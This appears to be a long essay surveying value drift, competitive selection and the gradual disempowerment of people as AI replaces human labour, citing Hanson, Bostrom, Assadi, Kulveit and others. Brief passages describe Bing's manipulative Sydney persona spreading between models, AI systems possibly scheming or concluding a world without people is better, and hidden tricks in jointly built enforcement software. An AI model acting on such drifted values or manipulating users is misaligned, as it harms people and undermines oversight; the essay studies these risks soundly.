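Societies also pass on their values imperfectly. Hanson argues that human values have changed enormously, mostly through competition, accident and new technology rather than careful reasoning. In *Our Big Oops*, he writes that three centuries ago there were hundreds of thousands of largely separate peasant cultures. War, famine and disease destroyed those whose customs worked badly, and their neighbours took over. Today a single elite culture dominates the world, and cultures hardly ever die. Activists push for large changes in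 customs, while the world economy doubles in less than twenty years. Hanson compares this to driving faster on a winding road while paying less attention to steering.

Hanson thinks selection still works well for technology and business methods, because one firm can try something new while the rest wait to see what happens. It works badly for norms that a whole society shares, such as when to marry and what earns respect. His main evidence of trouble is falling fertility. He expects the population to shrink and innovation eventually to stop, while insular religious groups such as the Amish keep doubling every twenty years. At that rate, a group of 300,000 people would grow to almost ten billion in three centuries.

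*Considerations on Cultural Drift* accepts that modern culture is badly adapted but doubts this forecast. It quotes the anthropologist Robert Boyd, who thinks innovation now depends more on specialised institutions than on the number of people. Hanson acknowledges that AI could also make up for a shortage of researchers.

Hanson calls a culture "maladaptive" if it tends not to last, even if it is good to live in. He thinks weaker selection has probably given us more leisure and democracy and less war, which many people would call progress. Reviving poverty, war and disease would strengthen selection, but Hanson admits that the harm would be severe. Still, good values do little for later generations if the societies that hold them disappear.

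In *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds*, Hanson expects the values of digital minds to change faster than ours but to face much stronger selection, since competition could push their wages down to subsistence. He thinks we should accept changes in their values if human values would have changed in similar ways and to a similar degree without digital minds.

Hanson does not see AI descendants as a special case. His Quillette article *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023) calls future AIs "literally our descendants". We are training them to value things like friendship, law and music, and he expects them to pass these values on when they build better AIs. *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (Hanson, 2025) disputes the usual argument for fearing them. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that we can't predict what a mind will want from the process that shaped it, and that a powerful mind with unpredictable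 wants will probably kill us. Hanson replies that the same reasoning applies to any descendants changed by training or selection, including human ones, yet hardly anyone wants to prevent our great-grandchildren from existing.

### Carlsmith's reply

In an essay on Hanson's critique, Carlsmith replies that Hanson has not shown that AI values will resemble ours. Making a machine suited to a job in a human economy may not give it human values, and laws may not protect us if machines hold most of the power.

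Suppose Hanson is right about people, and human values, left alone, would drift until our descendants created a world we would find worthless even after careful thought. Carlsmith also argues that this would be a reason to worry more about our descendants, not less about AI.

Hanson asks whether we aren't glad that the ancient Greeks failed to make us more like them. Carlsmith answers that almost anyone is glad to have their own values. If we accidentally created beings that wanted to maximise suffering, they too would be glad that we hadn't interfered. A better test is whether the Greeks themselves would be glad if they understood what had happened. Aristotle defended slavery, but perhaps we could have convinced him otherwise. If so, abolition was an improvement by his own deeper standards. Hanson can't easily use this answer, because he denies that reasoning had much to do with such changes.

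We can also influence which values future minds have without brainwashing anyone. Carlsmith imagines a boulder rolling towards a button that will create Sally, who wants only paperclips. If we divert the boulder to a button that creates Bill, who believes in moral duties, we have not altered Sally's mind, because she never existed. Carlsmith is still uneasy about exercising this much control over the future, and thinks Hanson is right to draw attention to it.

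People and machines may also differ in how far their values can drift. In *Tales from the Drift Wars*, Frank Lantz paraphrases a debate in which the AI researcher Katja Grace suggested that people have a stable core of values, such as experiencing happiness, perhaps because of our biology. Hanson replied that ancient people cared much less about happiness than we do, and that anthropology shows how varied human values can be. He is right about the variety, but babies in every culture still need food and affection, and they grow up able to suffer from their culture's customs and complain about them. Our biology is a little like the unchanged network in Stroganov's experiment, and machines that redesign themselves need not have anything similar.

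Hanson says he isn't sure why it should matter that AI values might change faster in calendar time, if the minds involved go through just as much along the way. It matters because people would have less time to notice and correct a mistake.

### Drift or lock-in?

Not every change in values is a loss, and to tell which changes are, we have to look at how people came to hold the new values. Suppose that by 2100 most people think it acceptable to leave elderly parents in the care of robots. They might think so because the robots turned out to be kind and the parents preferred the robots to their busy children. If we knew this, we might well come to agree. Or it might be because the company that sells the robots has taught two generations of children to find old people boring. Few of us would endorse that change, however much we knew about it. An opinion poll in 2100 could give the same result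 in either case.

This test is hard to apply. We can't ask Aristotle, and people who reflect carefully may still disagree. The company's customers might insist that they had thought it through. But the test does rule out changes that depend on deceiving people or altering their brains, or that happen only because one group outcompeted another.

AI might make it possible to lock in good values permanently, which would prevent drift but also preserve our mistakes. If ancient Athens had built incorruptible machines to enforce its values forever, it would still have slaves. In an interview with Rob Wiblin, the philosopher Will MacAskill argued that locking in today's best guesses could make permanent some errors that we can't yet see.

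In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues that people should eventually give most important decisions to AI systems that revise their values through moral argument. Developers should first have strong evidence that the systems are not scheming, and the systems' values should change only in response to good reasons. But a system's view of what counts as a good reason can also drift. If it concluded that a world without people would be better, we might not know whether it was right. Bentham's Bulldog suggests a deal much like Bostrom's compromise over the Milky Way, with current human values governing our own region of space. The deal would protect people only as long as the AI systems' changing values still favoured keeping it.

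Preserving people's ability to reverse decisions may be safer than preserving any particular set of values. The United States banned alcohol by constitutional amendment in 1919 and repealed the ban in 1933. Voters could correct the mistake because the ban had left the procedure for amending the constitution intact. A self-improving civilisation could similarly let its values change while making it very hard for anyone, including its machines, to remove people's power to object and undo what they regret. People would need enough time to use that power, so the civilisation would sometimes have to wait for them while less patient rivals went ahead.

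## How competition can produce a future nobody chose

A society that waits for its members to think again may fall behind one that doesn't. The same thing happens on a small scale. Suppose one parcel delivery firm in a town gives its drivers an hour for lunch and another gives them ten minutes, which lets it charge slightly less. If customers choose on price, the second firm grows and the first shrinks, unless the first firm's owner cuts the lunch hour too. Eventually no driver in town has a proper lunch, even if both owners and most of the customers would have liked them to have one.

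Competition can produce a future nobody chose through selection, which happens whenever ways of doing things differ, persist or get copied, and affect how fast the people who use them grow in wealth or numbers. A king who taxes heavily to pay for an army may conquer a neighbour whose subjects live better. A religion that encourages large families can spread without converting anyone. Selection can also favour what people value, as when customers choose the bakery with the better bread, but only while providing it helps a competitor win.

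Scott Alexander's essay *Meditations on Moloch* (2014) is the best-known popular statement of the worry. Alexander imagines rats that arrive on a fertile island, live at leisure and make art. They multiply until food runs short. Some then give up art to spend more time looking for food, and slightly more of their young survive. After enough generations there are no artists left, and any rats that tried to revive art would die out. According to Alexander, four things have so far protected us from the same fate: spare resources, physical limits such as the length of a pregnancy, firms' and politicians' need to please people, and coordination. He expects technology to weaken the first three and doubts that coordination will improve enough to make up for it.

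### Did anyone choose farming?

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi defines an evolutionary future as one where, because of competition, the world develops "in a direction that almost no one would have chosen". Such a future differs greatly and lastingly from what the most powerful actors would have picked beforehand, if they could have. The definition excludes compromises that leave all of them a little dissatisfied, and competition that people set up on purpose, such as an election. An evolutionary future need not be bad, and could even be friendly to humanity.

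Assadi's main historical example is farming. Farmers got more food from an area of land than hunter-gatherers did, so they became more numerous and tended to win when the two groups fought over land. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming. Yet Assadi writes that early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers. The writer Jared Diamond called farming the worst mistake in human history, but Assadi replies that it wasn't a mistake, because nobody made the decision.

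Cortell-Nicolau, Rivas and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic interactions between the last hunter-gatherers and the first farmers*, describe this competition mathematically. If H is the number of hunter-gatherers and F the number of farmers, then

dH/dt = γ<sub>H</sub>H(1 − H/K<sub>H</sub>) − δ<sub>H</sub>HF

dF/dt = γ<sub>F</sub>F(1 − F/K<sub>F</sub>) + ηδ<sub>H</sub>HF − δ<sub>F</sub>HF.

The first term in each equation is the group's own growth, at a rate γ that slows as the group approaches K, the largest population its way of life can support. For farmers, γ also includes new arrivals. The terms with δ are losses from contact with the other group, through violence, disease, lost hunting grounds or people moving away. A proportion η of the lost hunter-gatherers become farmers. Health matters only through its effect on population size.

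They fitted the model to radiocarbon dates from three regions. These are the average estimates, counted from the start of contact:

| Region | Farmers outnumber hunter-gatherers | Hunter-gatherers disappear |
|---|---|---|
| Eastern Iberia | 175 years | 341 years |
| Kyushu, Japan | 417 years | 523 years |
| Denmark | 458 years | 735 years |

The Danish figure is the least certain because some hunter-gatherers remained at the end of the period in more than half of the simulations that fitted the evidence. For these regions, the researchers considered only outcomes in which farming lasts, so the model estimates how fast farmers took over but doesn't test whether the takeover was inevitable.

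Recent archaeology supports the claim about health, but less strongly than the phrase "worst mistake" suggests. Much of the evidence concerns height, because children who are hungry or often ill grow less. *Life History Transitions at the Origins of Agriculture* cites a review that found falling height in 14 analyses from several continents, though in some regions people stayed the same height or grew taller. *An integrative skeletal and paleogenomic analysis of stature variation* (Marciniak, Bergey and colleagues, 2022) compared the skeletons of 167 prehistoric Europeans with the heights their DNA predicted. Relative to earlier hunter-gatherers, the first farmers were 3.8 cm shorter than expected. After the researchers also allowed for differences in ancestry, the gap fell to 2.8 cm and could have been due to chance (P = 0.12). People regained the lost height in later periods, while still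 farming.

Farming may not have started the decline either. Parkinson, Stoddart and colleagues (2023) found in *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* that people in the central Mediterranean had been getting shorter for many thousands of years before farming arrived about 8,100 years ago. Even the steepest part of the fall began about 900 years before farming arrived. Average height reached its lowest point about 6,500 years ago, well after a population boom.

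Other evidence is less ambiguous. *Stress indicators in past Mesopotamian populations from the Hamrin Basin* cites research in the Nile basin that found the frequency of tooth enamel defects, a sign of childhood stress, rose from about 40% to 70% when farming began. According to *When parental care hurts*, the move to farming seems to have increased child mortality on average, because infections spread more easily in denser settlements.

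A way of life can spread even if it harms health, as long as it brings enough extra births. In *Women's subsistence strategies predict fertility across cultures, but context matters*, a comparison of present-day small-scale societies, people who did more farming tended to have more children. So farming probably spread even though it harmed health, although the harm varied a lot and was not permanent.

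"Nobody chose it" describes only the overall outcome. A family that planted wheat to get through the winter chose to do so, but it did not choose a world with almost no hunter-gatherers. Assadi can only guess that most people would have voted against such a world, but no vote was possible.

### Does evolution tend towards the good?

In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) makes two objections to the view that we can trust evolution and competition to bring improvement in the end. He calls this view Panglossian, after the incurable optimist in Voltaire's *Candide*. One reason to hold it is that most people alive today are healthier and richer than nearly all their ancestors, including hunter-gatherers.

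The first is that we might have been lucky. Suppose that on 999 of every 1,000 planets with life, life dies out before intelligence evolves. Everyone who wonders about life's prospects lives on one of the other planets and looks back on billions of years of success. They would see that record whether life's prospects were good or terrible, so it is little evidence of either. This is called an observation selection effect. It is a strong objection to optimism based on the history of life, but a weaker one to optimism based on the past few centuries, since people would have been here to notice if living standards had stagnated.

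Bostrom's second objection is that whatever caused past progress may stop. Humanity is in what he calls an evolutionary disequilibrium, because our desires evolved in conditions that no longer exist. A man who wanted as many descendants as possible would donate to every sperm bank that accepted him. Few men do, because we evolved to desire sex and love children, which until recently was enough to make people reproduce. If technology stayed as it is now, people who wanted large families or disliked contraception would gradually become more common. Bostrom mentions the Hutterites, a religious group opposed to birth control, whose women have had nine children each on average.

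Average income rises only while the economy grows faster than the population. So far it has, partly because people want few children and take years to raise them. Neither restraint would apply to uploads, which are minds run on computers from detailed scans of human brains. An upload could copy itself almost instantly. If one upload and its copies doubled in number every week, there would be about 4.5 quadrillion of them after a year. No economy could keep up, so each copy's income would fall until it barely covered the cost of running that copy. Settling other planets would not help for long, because even if settlers travelled at the speed of light, the resources within reach would grow far more slowly than a population that keeps doubling.

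### Mindless outsourcers, and all work and no fun

Bostrom describes two ways in which such competition could remove what we value while society becomes ever more complex and productive.

In the first, uploads learn to connect parts of different minds. An upload that needs to do its accounts buys time on a specialised arithmetic module and stops maintaining its own ability to add. Others hire modules to speak for them, or to manage their money and personal lives. Uploads that do everything themselves lose out to more efficient competitors. Eventually there may be no complete minds left, only modules trading services. If neither the modules nor any combination of them is conscious, the society could be immensely rich without anyone to enjoy it.

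This depends on whether minds like ours are an efficient way to group abilities. Perhaps a mathematical module works well only with the language module it developed alongside. Bostrom accepts that this could be true but sees no compelling reason to be confident of it, since our minds evolved under the limits of biological brains.

In the second scenario, the workers remain conscious but no longer do anything worthwhile for its own sake. Humour, love, games, dancing and friendship were useful to our ancestors, or at least didn't hold them back, but in future the fittest way of life might be endless dull work to improve "the eighth decimal of some economic output measure".

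We can set out the argument behind both scenarios like this:

1. Much of what makes life good uses time or resources that could go into growth or copying.
2. Agents that give it up will therefore grow faster than those that keep it.
3. Without coordination, the faster-growing agents will eventually control nearly everything.

Therefore, without coordination, much of what makes life good will disappear or become very rare.

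Competition might not preserve play and art, even though they can serve as hard-to-fake signals of a person's qualities. A peacock's tail impresses peahens because only a healthy bird can bear the burden of it. Writing poetry or giving a lavish party may similarly show that someone has talent or money to spare. But much of this display in nature serves to attract mates, which uploads would not need. Uploads might also have easier ways to prove their qualities. A bank already prefers to see a customer's statements rather than his Rolex, and future auditors might inspect a mind directly. Some hard-to-fake signals are also not worth preserving. Chiefs of the Kwakiutl, a people of the Pacific Northwest, competed by publicly destroying large amounts of their own wealth, and young men in gangs signal their toughness through violence.

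A better reason to doubt the scenarios is that the first premise may be only partly true. People who never rest make mistakes, and researchers who enjoy playing with ideas sometimes discover useful things. Competition would then preserve some fun, but only as much as helped in competing. Bostrom argues that we have no strong reason to think evolution would or wouldn't lead to these scenarios by default, and he doesn't claim that either is likely.

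### How fast does a small advantage grow?

Suppose two groups start with equal wealth, and wealth earns 5% a year. The first group reinvests everything it earns. The second reinvests four-fifths and spends the rest on what it values, such as music and looking after the old, so it grows by only 4% a year. After 500 years the first group is about 120 times as rich as the second (1.05/1.04)<sup>500</sup>, which now has less than 1% of their combined wealth.

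Self-improvement could shorten those five centuries. If wealth earned 100% a year and the second group reinvested nine-tenths of its earnings, the two groups would grow by 100% and 90% a year. The same 120-fold gap would open in about 93 years, even though the second group gave up a smaller fraction of its growth than before.

It is less obvious that the second group has suffered. After 500 years of 4% growth, it would be about 330 million times richer than when it started. Bostrom distinguishes between a losing group that runs out of resources and dies out and one that survives while its share of the world steadily shrinks. He thinks the second outcome would still be a disaster, because the winners would use up resources that could have supported better lives. By the standard of friendliness, however, it could be quite good for the people in the slower group.

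Their safety would depend on keeping what they had. Real growth eventually runs into limits of land, energy and materials, after which one group can expand only by taking resources from the other. A group with less than 1% of the wealth would probably struggle to defend its property or to stop the richer group from changing the law.

Nintil's *slaying alexanders moloch*, a reply to Alexander's essay, objects that such stories assume people are completely selfish, and argues that the outlook would be much better if they were only 95% selfish. The growth example partly supports this. If the second group spent only a twentieth of its 5% return on what it valued, it would be just 3.3 times poorer than the first after 500 years. So when growth is slow, a group can be a little generous for a long time without falling far behind. But with a return of 100%, the same generosity would leave it 120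 times poorer in about 190 years. Even slightly unselfish people may also be much better at making and enforcing agreements, which is probably the stronger reason for hope.

### Three ways out

Bostrom argues that it is too late to prevent ruthless competitors from arising, because some people alive today would happily copy themselves and give up leisure to get ahead. He prefers to change which traits competition rewards. A government could tax outsourcing and use the money to subsidise complete, conscious minds. But a country that did this alone would grow more slowly than its rivals, so selection among countries would undo the policy. Bostrom concludes that only a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level, could control evolution. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, a stable alliance of leading powers,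 or even a moral code that everyone enforced.

Assadi lists three things that could prevent an evolutionary future: a world government, strong coordination between separate powers, and a strong defensive advantage.

A world government could ban practices that competition rewards but nobody wants. Human societies have grown from small bands to superpowers, which suggests that a world state may come next, but no state has ever ruled the whole world. Countries might give up their powers voluntarily, or one might conquer the rest. Rapid self-improvement makes conquest more plausible. The industrial revolution took Britain from about 1% of the world economy to about 15%, and a similar leap could take a country from 15% today to 95%. A world government would also have to last, because if it collapsed even after a million years, competition could still shape most of the future.

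Separate powers can sometimes coordinate without a ruler. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, stopped overfishing by limiting licences, dividing the sea into numbered spots and drawing lots for them. Each boat moved one spot a day, so everyone got a turn at the best ones. The fishers enforced the rules themselves.

Nations find this harder because they often can't trust one another to keep a bargain. Assadi discusses treaties that require each country to deposit a large sum, which it loses if it cheats, and robots that rivals build together to enforce an agreement. But tricks can be hidden in jointly built machines. In a 2015 programming contest, entrants wrote software for an imaginary nuclear inspection. The software had to look honest to expert judges while passing fake warheads as real, and the winning program could approve an object that contained very little nuclear material.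 AI systems might try to build trust by reading one another's code, as Salib hopes, but Assadi too doubts that they could interpret it if they resemble today's neural networks.

The third way out is for defence to become so much easier than attack that a group can safely ignore its competitors. The people of the Andaman Islands remained hunter-gatherers long after farmers had taken over the mainland, because nobody could reach them. Space may offer similar protection, since in tens of billions of years its expansion will cut groups of galaxies off from one another. Assadi notes that a group could also compete as hard as anyone until it was secure, and only then start living by its values. It would have to be very patient and keep those values in the meantime.

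The disagreement with Bostrom is mainly about defence. His singleton can be an alliance or a shared moral code, so it covers world government and the strongest forms of coordination. But Bostrom assumes that a slower-growing power will in the long run become marginal or extinct, or have to give up its policies. If defence is strong enough, such a power can become marginal and still be left alone.

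### Multiplying the chances of failure

Assadi suggests a way to estimate the risk. If an evolutionary future is inevitable when all three ways out fail, its probability is at least

P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others).

The real probability could be higher, because a world government might exist and still fail to control competition. With some assumed figures, the calculation looks like this:

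| Chance of failure | Pessimist | Optimist |
|---|---|---|
| World government | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Strong coordination, given no world government | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Strong defensive advantage, given neither | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Evolutionary future, at least | 29% | 6% |

Someone equally confident in each way out would have to be about 79% sure of each one to get the result below 1%. Assadi argues that dismissing the possibility takes a great deal of confidence, whatever the exact figures. The calculation also assumes that humanity survives and keeps control of its AI systems. A 10% chance that it doesn't would lower the pessimist's 29% to 26%.

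The assumption of inevitability is more questionable. Uncontrolled competition might produce a world that many people would have chosen, just as competition between bakers sometimes produces good bread. If we thought this would happen half the time, the pessimist's figure would fall to about 15%. That would still be the probability of an unchosen future, which might not be a bad one.

### Does selection have enough time?

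Modern societies keep many practices that seem to put them at a disadvantage. Assadi gives the example of nuclear power, which many countries restrict more tightly than fossil fuels, although it is generally safer and pollution from fossil fuels makes workers ill. Constitutions and religions have also lasted for centuries, though they are not obviously the most competitive ones. If selection were as powerful as Bostrom and Alexander fear, we might expect it to have removed these practices and institutions.

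Assadi replies that present conditions are unusual. Most societies live far above subsistence, so they can tolerate some inefficiency. Selection also needs time and stable conditions, and technology now changes too quickly for any practice to remain the best long enough to take over. Hanson thinks selection among whole cultures is now too weak. But if technology one day stops improving, whatever works best at that point could spread everywhere and stay there.

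This reply is a problem for anyone worried about rapid self-improvement, because the faster technology changes, the less time selection has to favour any particular practice. But the growth example suggests that faster growth speeds selection up. Both can be true, because a factory layout that suits one generation of robots may be obsolete before it spreads, while reinvesting more and copying whatever works are useful at almost any level of technology. Rapid change would therefore weaken selection for particular techniques but leave selection for ruthlessness largely intact.

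### The dangers of a single power

A singleton is the most reliable way to end competition, but it may also be the most dangerous. Bostrom acknowledges that it could become a permanent, global, oppressive regime. Assadi quotes the economist Bryan Caplan, who argues that a totalitarian world state would be unusually stable. It would have no freer or richer neighbours to show its rulers or subjects that another way of life was possible. Its rulers could also forbid change without falling behind anyone, whereas the rulers of a national dictatorship have to worry about losing a war or their best engineers.

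Assadi also doubts that we could do much to prevent an evolutionary future. If competition shapes history more than decisions do, a decision to end competition may not have much effect either.

Coordination between separate powers may therefore be more promising than a world government, as Assadi suggests in a footnote. It also need not restrict all competition. When governments agreed to limit CFCs, which damage the ozone layer, manufacturers could no longer gain an advantage by using them but went on competing in other ways. This didn't require a world government, but governments did have to recognise the danger and agree on a remedy before the damage became irreversible. Faster technological change would give them less time to do so.

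## What happens when institutions no longer need people

Even without laws or agreements, governments and firms have a reason to treat people well, because they need them. A government that lets its population starve soon runs short of taxpayers and soldiers, and a firm that treats its staff badly enough loses them to a rival. If machines did all this work more cheaply, governments and firms would still compete, but looking after people would no longer help them win.

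Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, base their case for pessimism on this possibility. They make six claims.

1. Governments, markets and other large institutions serve people fairly well at present, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. Two things keep them in line: deliberate acts such as voting and buying, and their reliance on people's work and thought.
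3. If institutions come to rely on people less, both kinds of control weaken, and results may drift away from what people want.
4. Where institutions already reward harmful results, AI systems may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The economy, culture and the state influence one another, so trouble in one can make the others worse.
6. If they all go wrong together, people will probably lose the ability to command resources or influence events, and perhaps even to keep themselves alive.

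This can happen without any machine seizing power, if firms, ministries and households just keep choosing whatever works better or costs less.

### Votes, purchases and being needed

People exercise explicit control when they vote, strike, boycott a company or choose one product over another. They exercise implicit control without deciding to, as when a government builds schools because it wants engineers, even if no parent has campaigned for one. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that we underrate implicit control because no society has ever been without it.

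Much of people's explicit control over institutions also depends on those institutions needing them. A strike works only if the employer needs the strikers, and a boycott works only if the customers have money to withhold. Elections partly depend on this too, even though a ballot counts the same whether or not the voter has a job. If a government loses an election and refuses to leave office, officials can stop work, taxpayers can keep their money and soldiers can disobey. If the government no longer needed these people, only law and custom would make it leave.

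However, law and custom can preserve a group's influence long after employers have stopped needing it. Pensioners neither work nor fight, yet politicians in many democracies are afraid to offend them. This example offers limited reassurance, because pensioners live among workers who are fond of them and expect to become pensioners themselves.

### Richer people in a much richer economy

Using figures from late 2024, Kulveit and colleagues report that about 60% of US GDP (the value of everything the country produces) goes to pay for labour, a share that has barely changed for over a century. Consumer spending is about 70% of GDP. The two shares add up to more than 100% because one measures income and the other measures spending. In such an economy, people mostly work to supply other people.

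Earlier machines took over particular tasks, and people moved to others. A calculator does the arithmetic, but somebody still has to decide what to calculate. An AI that could also decide what to calculate would leave fewer jobs to move to. Employers might also prefer AI because they pay social security contributions for people and must follow rules on wages and safety, few of which apply to software. Students who think AI will soon do most legal work may choose not to spend years studying law, so the supply of good human lawyers could shrink before AI can replace them.

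People may get little warning from wages. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise at first, then collapse before machines can do everything. The initial rise is possible because the few tasks that still need people can become very valuable.

Suppose people's incomes start at 60% of the economy and grow by 2% a year, while the economy grows by 20% a year and the population stays the same. Suppose also that people at first spend a third of their income on necessities, such as food, housing and heating, and that the prices of these rise by 10% a year.

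| Year | Whole economy | People's income | People's share | Cost of necessities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 60 | 60% | 20 |
| 10 | 619 | 73 | 11.8% | 52 |
| 20 | 3,834 | 89 | 2.3% | 135 |

If we ignore the last column, people are about 49% richer after 20 years, but they receive only 2.3% of all income. Kulveit and colleagues use the term relative disempowerment for this situation, in which people live better than before but have hardly any say in what the economy produces. Kulveit and colleagues consider this an enormous loss even if living standards never fall, because people could no longer direct resources to the ends they choose. This outcome might still count as friendly, since a couple with a good pension can be happy without any influence over the steel industry. But people with 2.3% of the income would struggle to defend what they had.

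The last column shows how they could lose it. If machines compete for land and energy and push up the price of necessities, then in the fifteenth year necessities cost more than people's entire income. This is absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet basic needs in a very rich economy. Official statistics might still show people getting richer, because a price index for the whole economy would mostly reflect what machines buy.

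### Firms that sell only to firms

If people spend so little, somebody else has to buy what the economy makes. In Slate Star Codex's *Ascended Economy?* (2016), Scott Alexander imagines that firms might sell to one another. He starts with a company that makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor wants to improve the world, its workers have families to support, its chief executive wants a yacht, and its shareholders are saving for retirement. The final customer is a mother who uses her car to drive her child to football.

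Alexander then replaces these people one by one. An algorithm designs the batteries, robots build them, software manages the company and an automated fund owns it. The batteries go into lorries that carry raw materials to other automated companies. Such an economy could open mines, build railways and grow very fast without benefiting anyone. In the simplest version, one firm turns steel into mining robots, another uses the robots to produce steel, and they trade with each other forever.

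Alexander himself doubts that this could happen except by accident. The first firms sell to people, the next ones sell to those firms, and so on, so every firm should ultimately serve some human demand. If one firm owns another, the chain of ownership should also end with human shareholders. But two pricing algorithms once accidentally drove the price of a book on fly genetics above $20 million by reacting to each other. In a chain of a hundred suppliers, each might also get its customer's needs slightly wrong, so that the last does something of no use to anyone. Even so, Alexander doesn't expect an ascended economy, mainly because he thinks a superintelligence would transform the world before people could build an economy around it.

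Such a loop could also form more deliberately. Suppose the owners of a fund have it reinvest everything for their grandchildren, who then do the same. The fund's firms could buy steel and robots from one another for centuries, always for the sake of people not yet born. Competition favours such owners, because those who reinvest the most end up with most of the wealth. The owners could still stop and spend the money, provided a court could make the fund pay. Alexander's reassuring point about shareholders therefore depends on people keeping enough power to enforce their property rights.

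### Ideas that can spread without people

Kulveit and colleagues apply similar reasoning to culture. Some ideas and habits, such as recipes and craft skills, spread because they help the people who adopt them, while others spread by exploiting people's weaknesses. Until now both kinds have needed living people to pass them on, which limits how harmful they can become. For example, a sect that forbids its members to eat will not last long. If AI systems wrote, recommended and discussed most cultural material, an idea could keep spreading even while it ruined the people who believed it.

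They see a small early example in Sydney, a moody and sometimes manipulative character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it and newspapers wrote about it, so Sydney entered the text that developers used to train later models. Some of those models from other companies easily slip into the same character. Sydney did little actual harm, and people spread it at least as much as machines did, so the example shows only that a pattern can pass from one model to the next through public writing.

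People could lose influence over culture even while their own art flourished. Indigenous artists in North America now have better tools and larger audiences than their ancestors, but their cultures are marginal in the countries where they live. Human culture might end up in a similar position. This part of the argument seems weaker than the economic part, because anyone who earns money by entertaining people has to keep offering them something they like. However, people can like things that aren't good for them, and AI systems could become very good at finding those things.

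### Governments without taxpayers or soldiers

States have needed people to pay taxes, run offices and fight. Kulveit and colleagues, following the sociologist Charles Tilly, think this need did much to make states more responsive. A ruler who wanted a productive workforce and a willing army had a reason to offer schooling and political rights.

The automation of armies and police may matter most. During the attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991, members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup soon collapsed. Armed drones that obeyed every order would have attacked. Even if a government never used such weapons on its own people, both it and they would know that it could. AI could also help the government find the organisers of a protest before the protest began.

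The economy, the state and public opinion influence one another. A healthy state might therefore correct a failing economy, or public opinion might correct the state, but damage can also spread between them. For decades, tobacco companies used their profits to influence both politicians and public attitudes to smoking. Companies that profit from replacing people could do the same.

Measures to protect people can also shift the problem from one institution to another. If a government taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income, people can buy food, but they depend on a government that no longer needs their taxes. If it also becomes responsible for protecting them from AI propaganda, it gains power over what they read. Such a policy might still be the best one available, but it makes people's welfare depend on how well they can control the government.

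### What oil shows about being needed

No state can yet do without people, but some, known as rentier states, get most of their money from natural resources instead of from taxing their citizens. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) argues that AI could give every government and large company similar incentives. In their view, powerful organisations look after ordinary people because people bring in taxes or profits and can threaten those organisations' hold on power. For example, technology companies have offered programmers free meals and laundry to keep them from leaving for a rival, but would lose that reason if they could buy the same work from a machine.

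One objection is that people will always want humans to do some jobs. Most parents, for example, would prefer a human teacher. Drago and Laine reply that the state would lose its economic reason to pay for the school. This is true, though the state could have other reasons to pay, such as wanting to win elections.

Drago and Laine's own examples of rentier states differ widely. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both received slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each was ruled by a single autocrat from the 1970s. Between 1971 and 2010, deaths of young children fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Drago and Laine cite research by Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog which suggests that credible threats of revolt pushed Oman and most other Gulf monarchies into building welfare states. Governments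 that didn't need their people's taxes apparently still provided for them out of fear. Drago and Laine expect surveillance and autonomous weapons to remove that fear.

Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, tested whether oil makes countries less democratic by comparing 113 states between 1971 and 1997, allowing for income, religion and other differences. In his model, relying on oil exports as heavily as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait did in the mid-1990s lowers a country's score on a ten-point democracy scale by 1.5 points. The effect is larger in poor countries. A country of 20 million people that began exporting $10 billion of oil a year would lose 0.93 points if its income per person had been $800, but only 0.16 if it had been $8,000.

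Exports of food and other crops had no such harmful effect. We would expect this if being needed protects people. Farming employs many workers and most of the money goes to private sellers, whereas oil employs few workers and most of the money can go to the state.

But perhaps oil-rich countries would have been undemocratic anyway. We can learn little about oil's effect from a monarchy that was already secure before anyone found oil. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, therefore looked at changes within each country over long periods. They found no link between growing reliance on natural resources and authoritarian rule, and many of their results suggested that resources helped democracy. Ross had reported in a footnote that oil's effect lost statistical significance in one such test of his own model, although most of the other effects did too.

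*The Big Oil Change* (Andersen and Ross, 2014) reanalysed Haber and Menaldo's data, which go back to 1800, and concluded that both sides were partly right. Before the 1970s, foreign companies took most of the profits from oil in poorer countries, and the paper found no strong evidence of harm in that period. Governments then seized the companies' assets or negotiated better contracts. After 1980, countries with little or no oil became democratic at more than twice the rate of oil producers. This timing supports the theory, since oil money can free a government from depending on its citizens only if the government receives it.

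Researchers still dispute whether oil harms democracy. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, argue that any such harm occurs overwhelmingly in the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula, and that oil may have modestly helped democracy elsewhere. Mexico and Indonesia both became democracies at the end of the twentieth century despite being major oil producers.

So the research on oil supports, at most, a tendency that good institutions can resist. Norway had been a stable democracy with an honest civil service for decades before it discovered oil, and its oil fund now holds over $300,000 for each citizen. But the comparison with oil states may make AI look safer than it is. Even the richest oil state needs soldiers, police and clerks, and has to plan for the day when the oil runs out. A government with capable enough machines might need hardly anyone and have no such day to plan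 for, so no existing state is a good guide to how it would behave.

### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that people in these scenarios are far too passive. He argues that Kulveit and colleagues count only the feedback that makes matters worse and leave out the feedback that would slow the process. People who feel threatened form movements that change what happens next. In 1811 and 1812 the Luddites, English textile workers, smashed the machines that threatened their trade, and farm workers did the same to threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, American screenwriters went on strike for rules on the use of AI, activists held hunger strikes, and saboteurs tried to corrupt the data on which developers train models.

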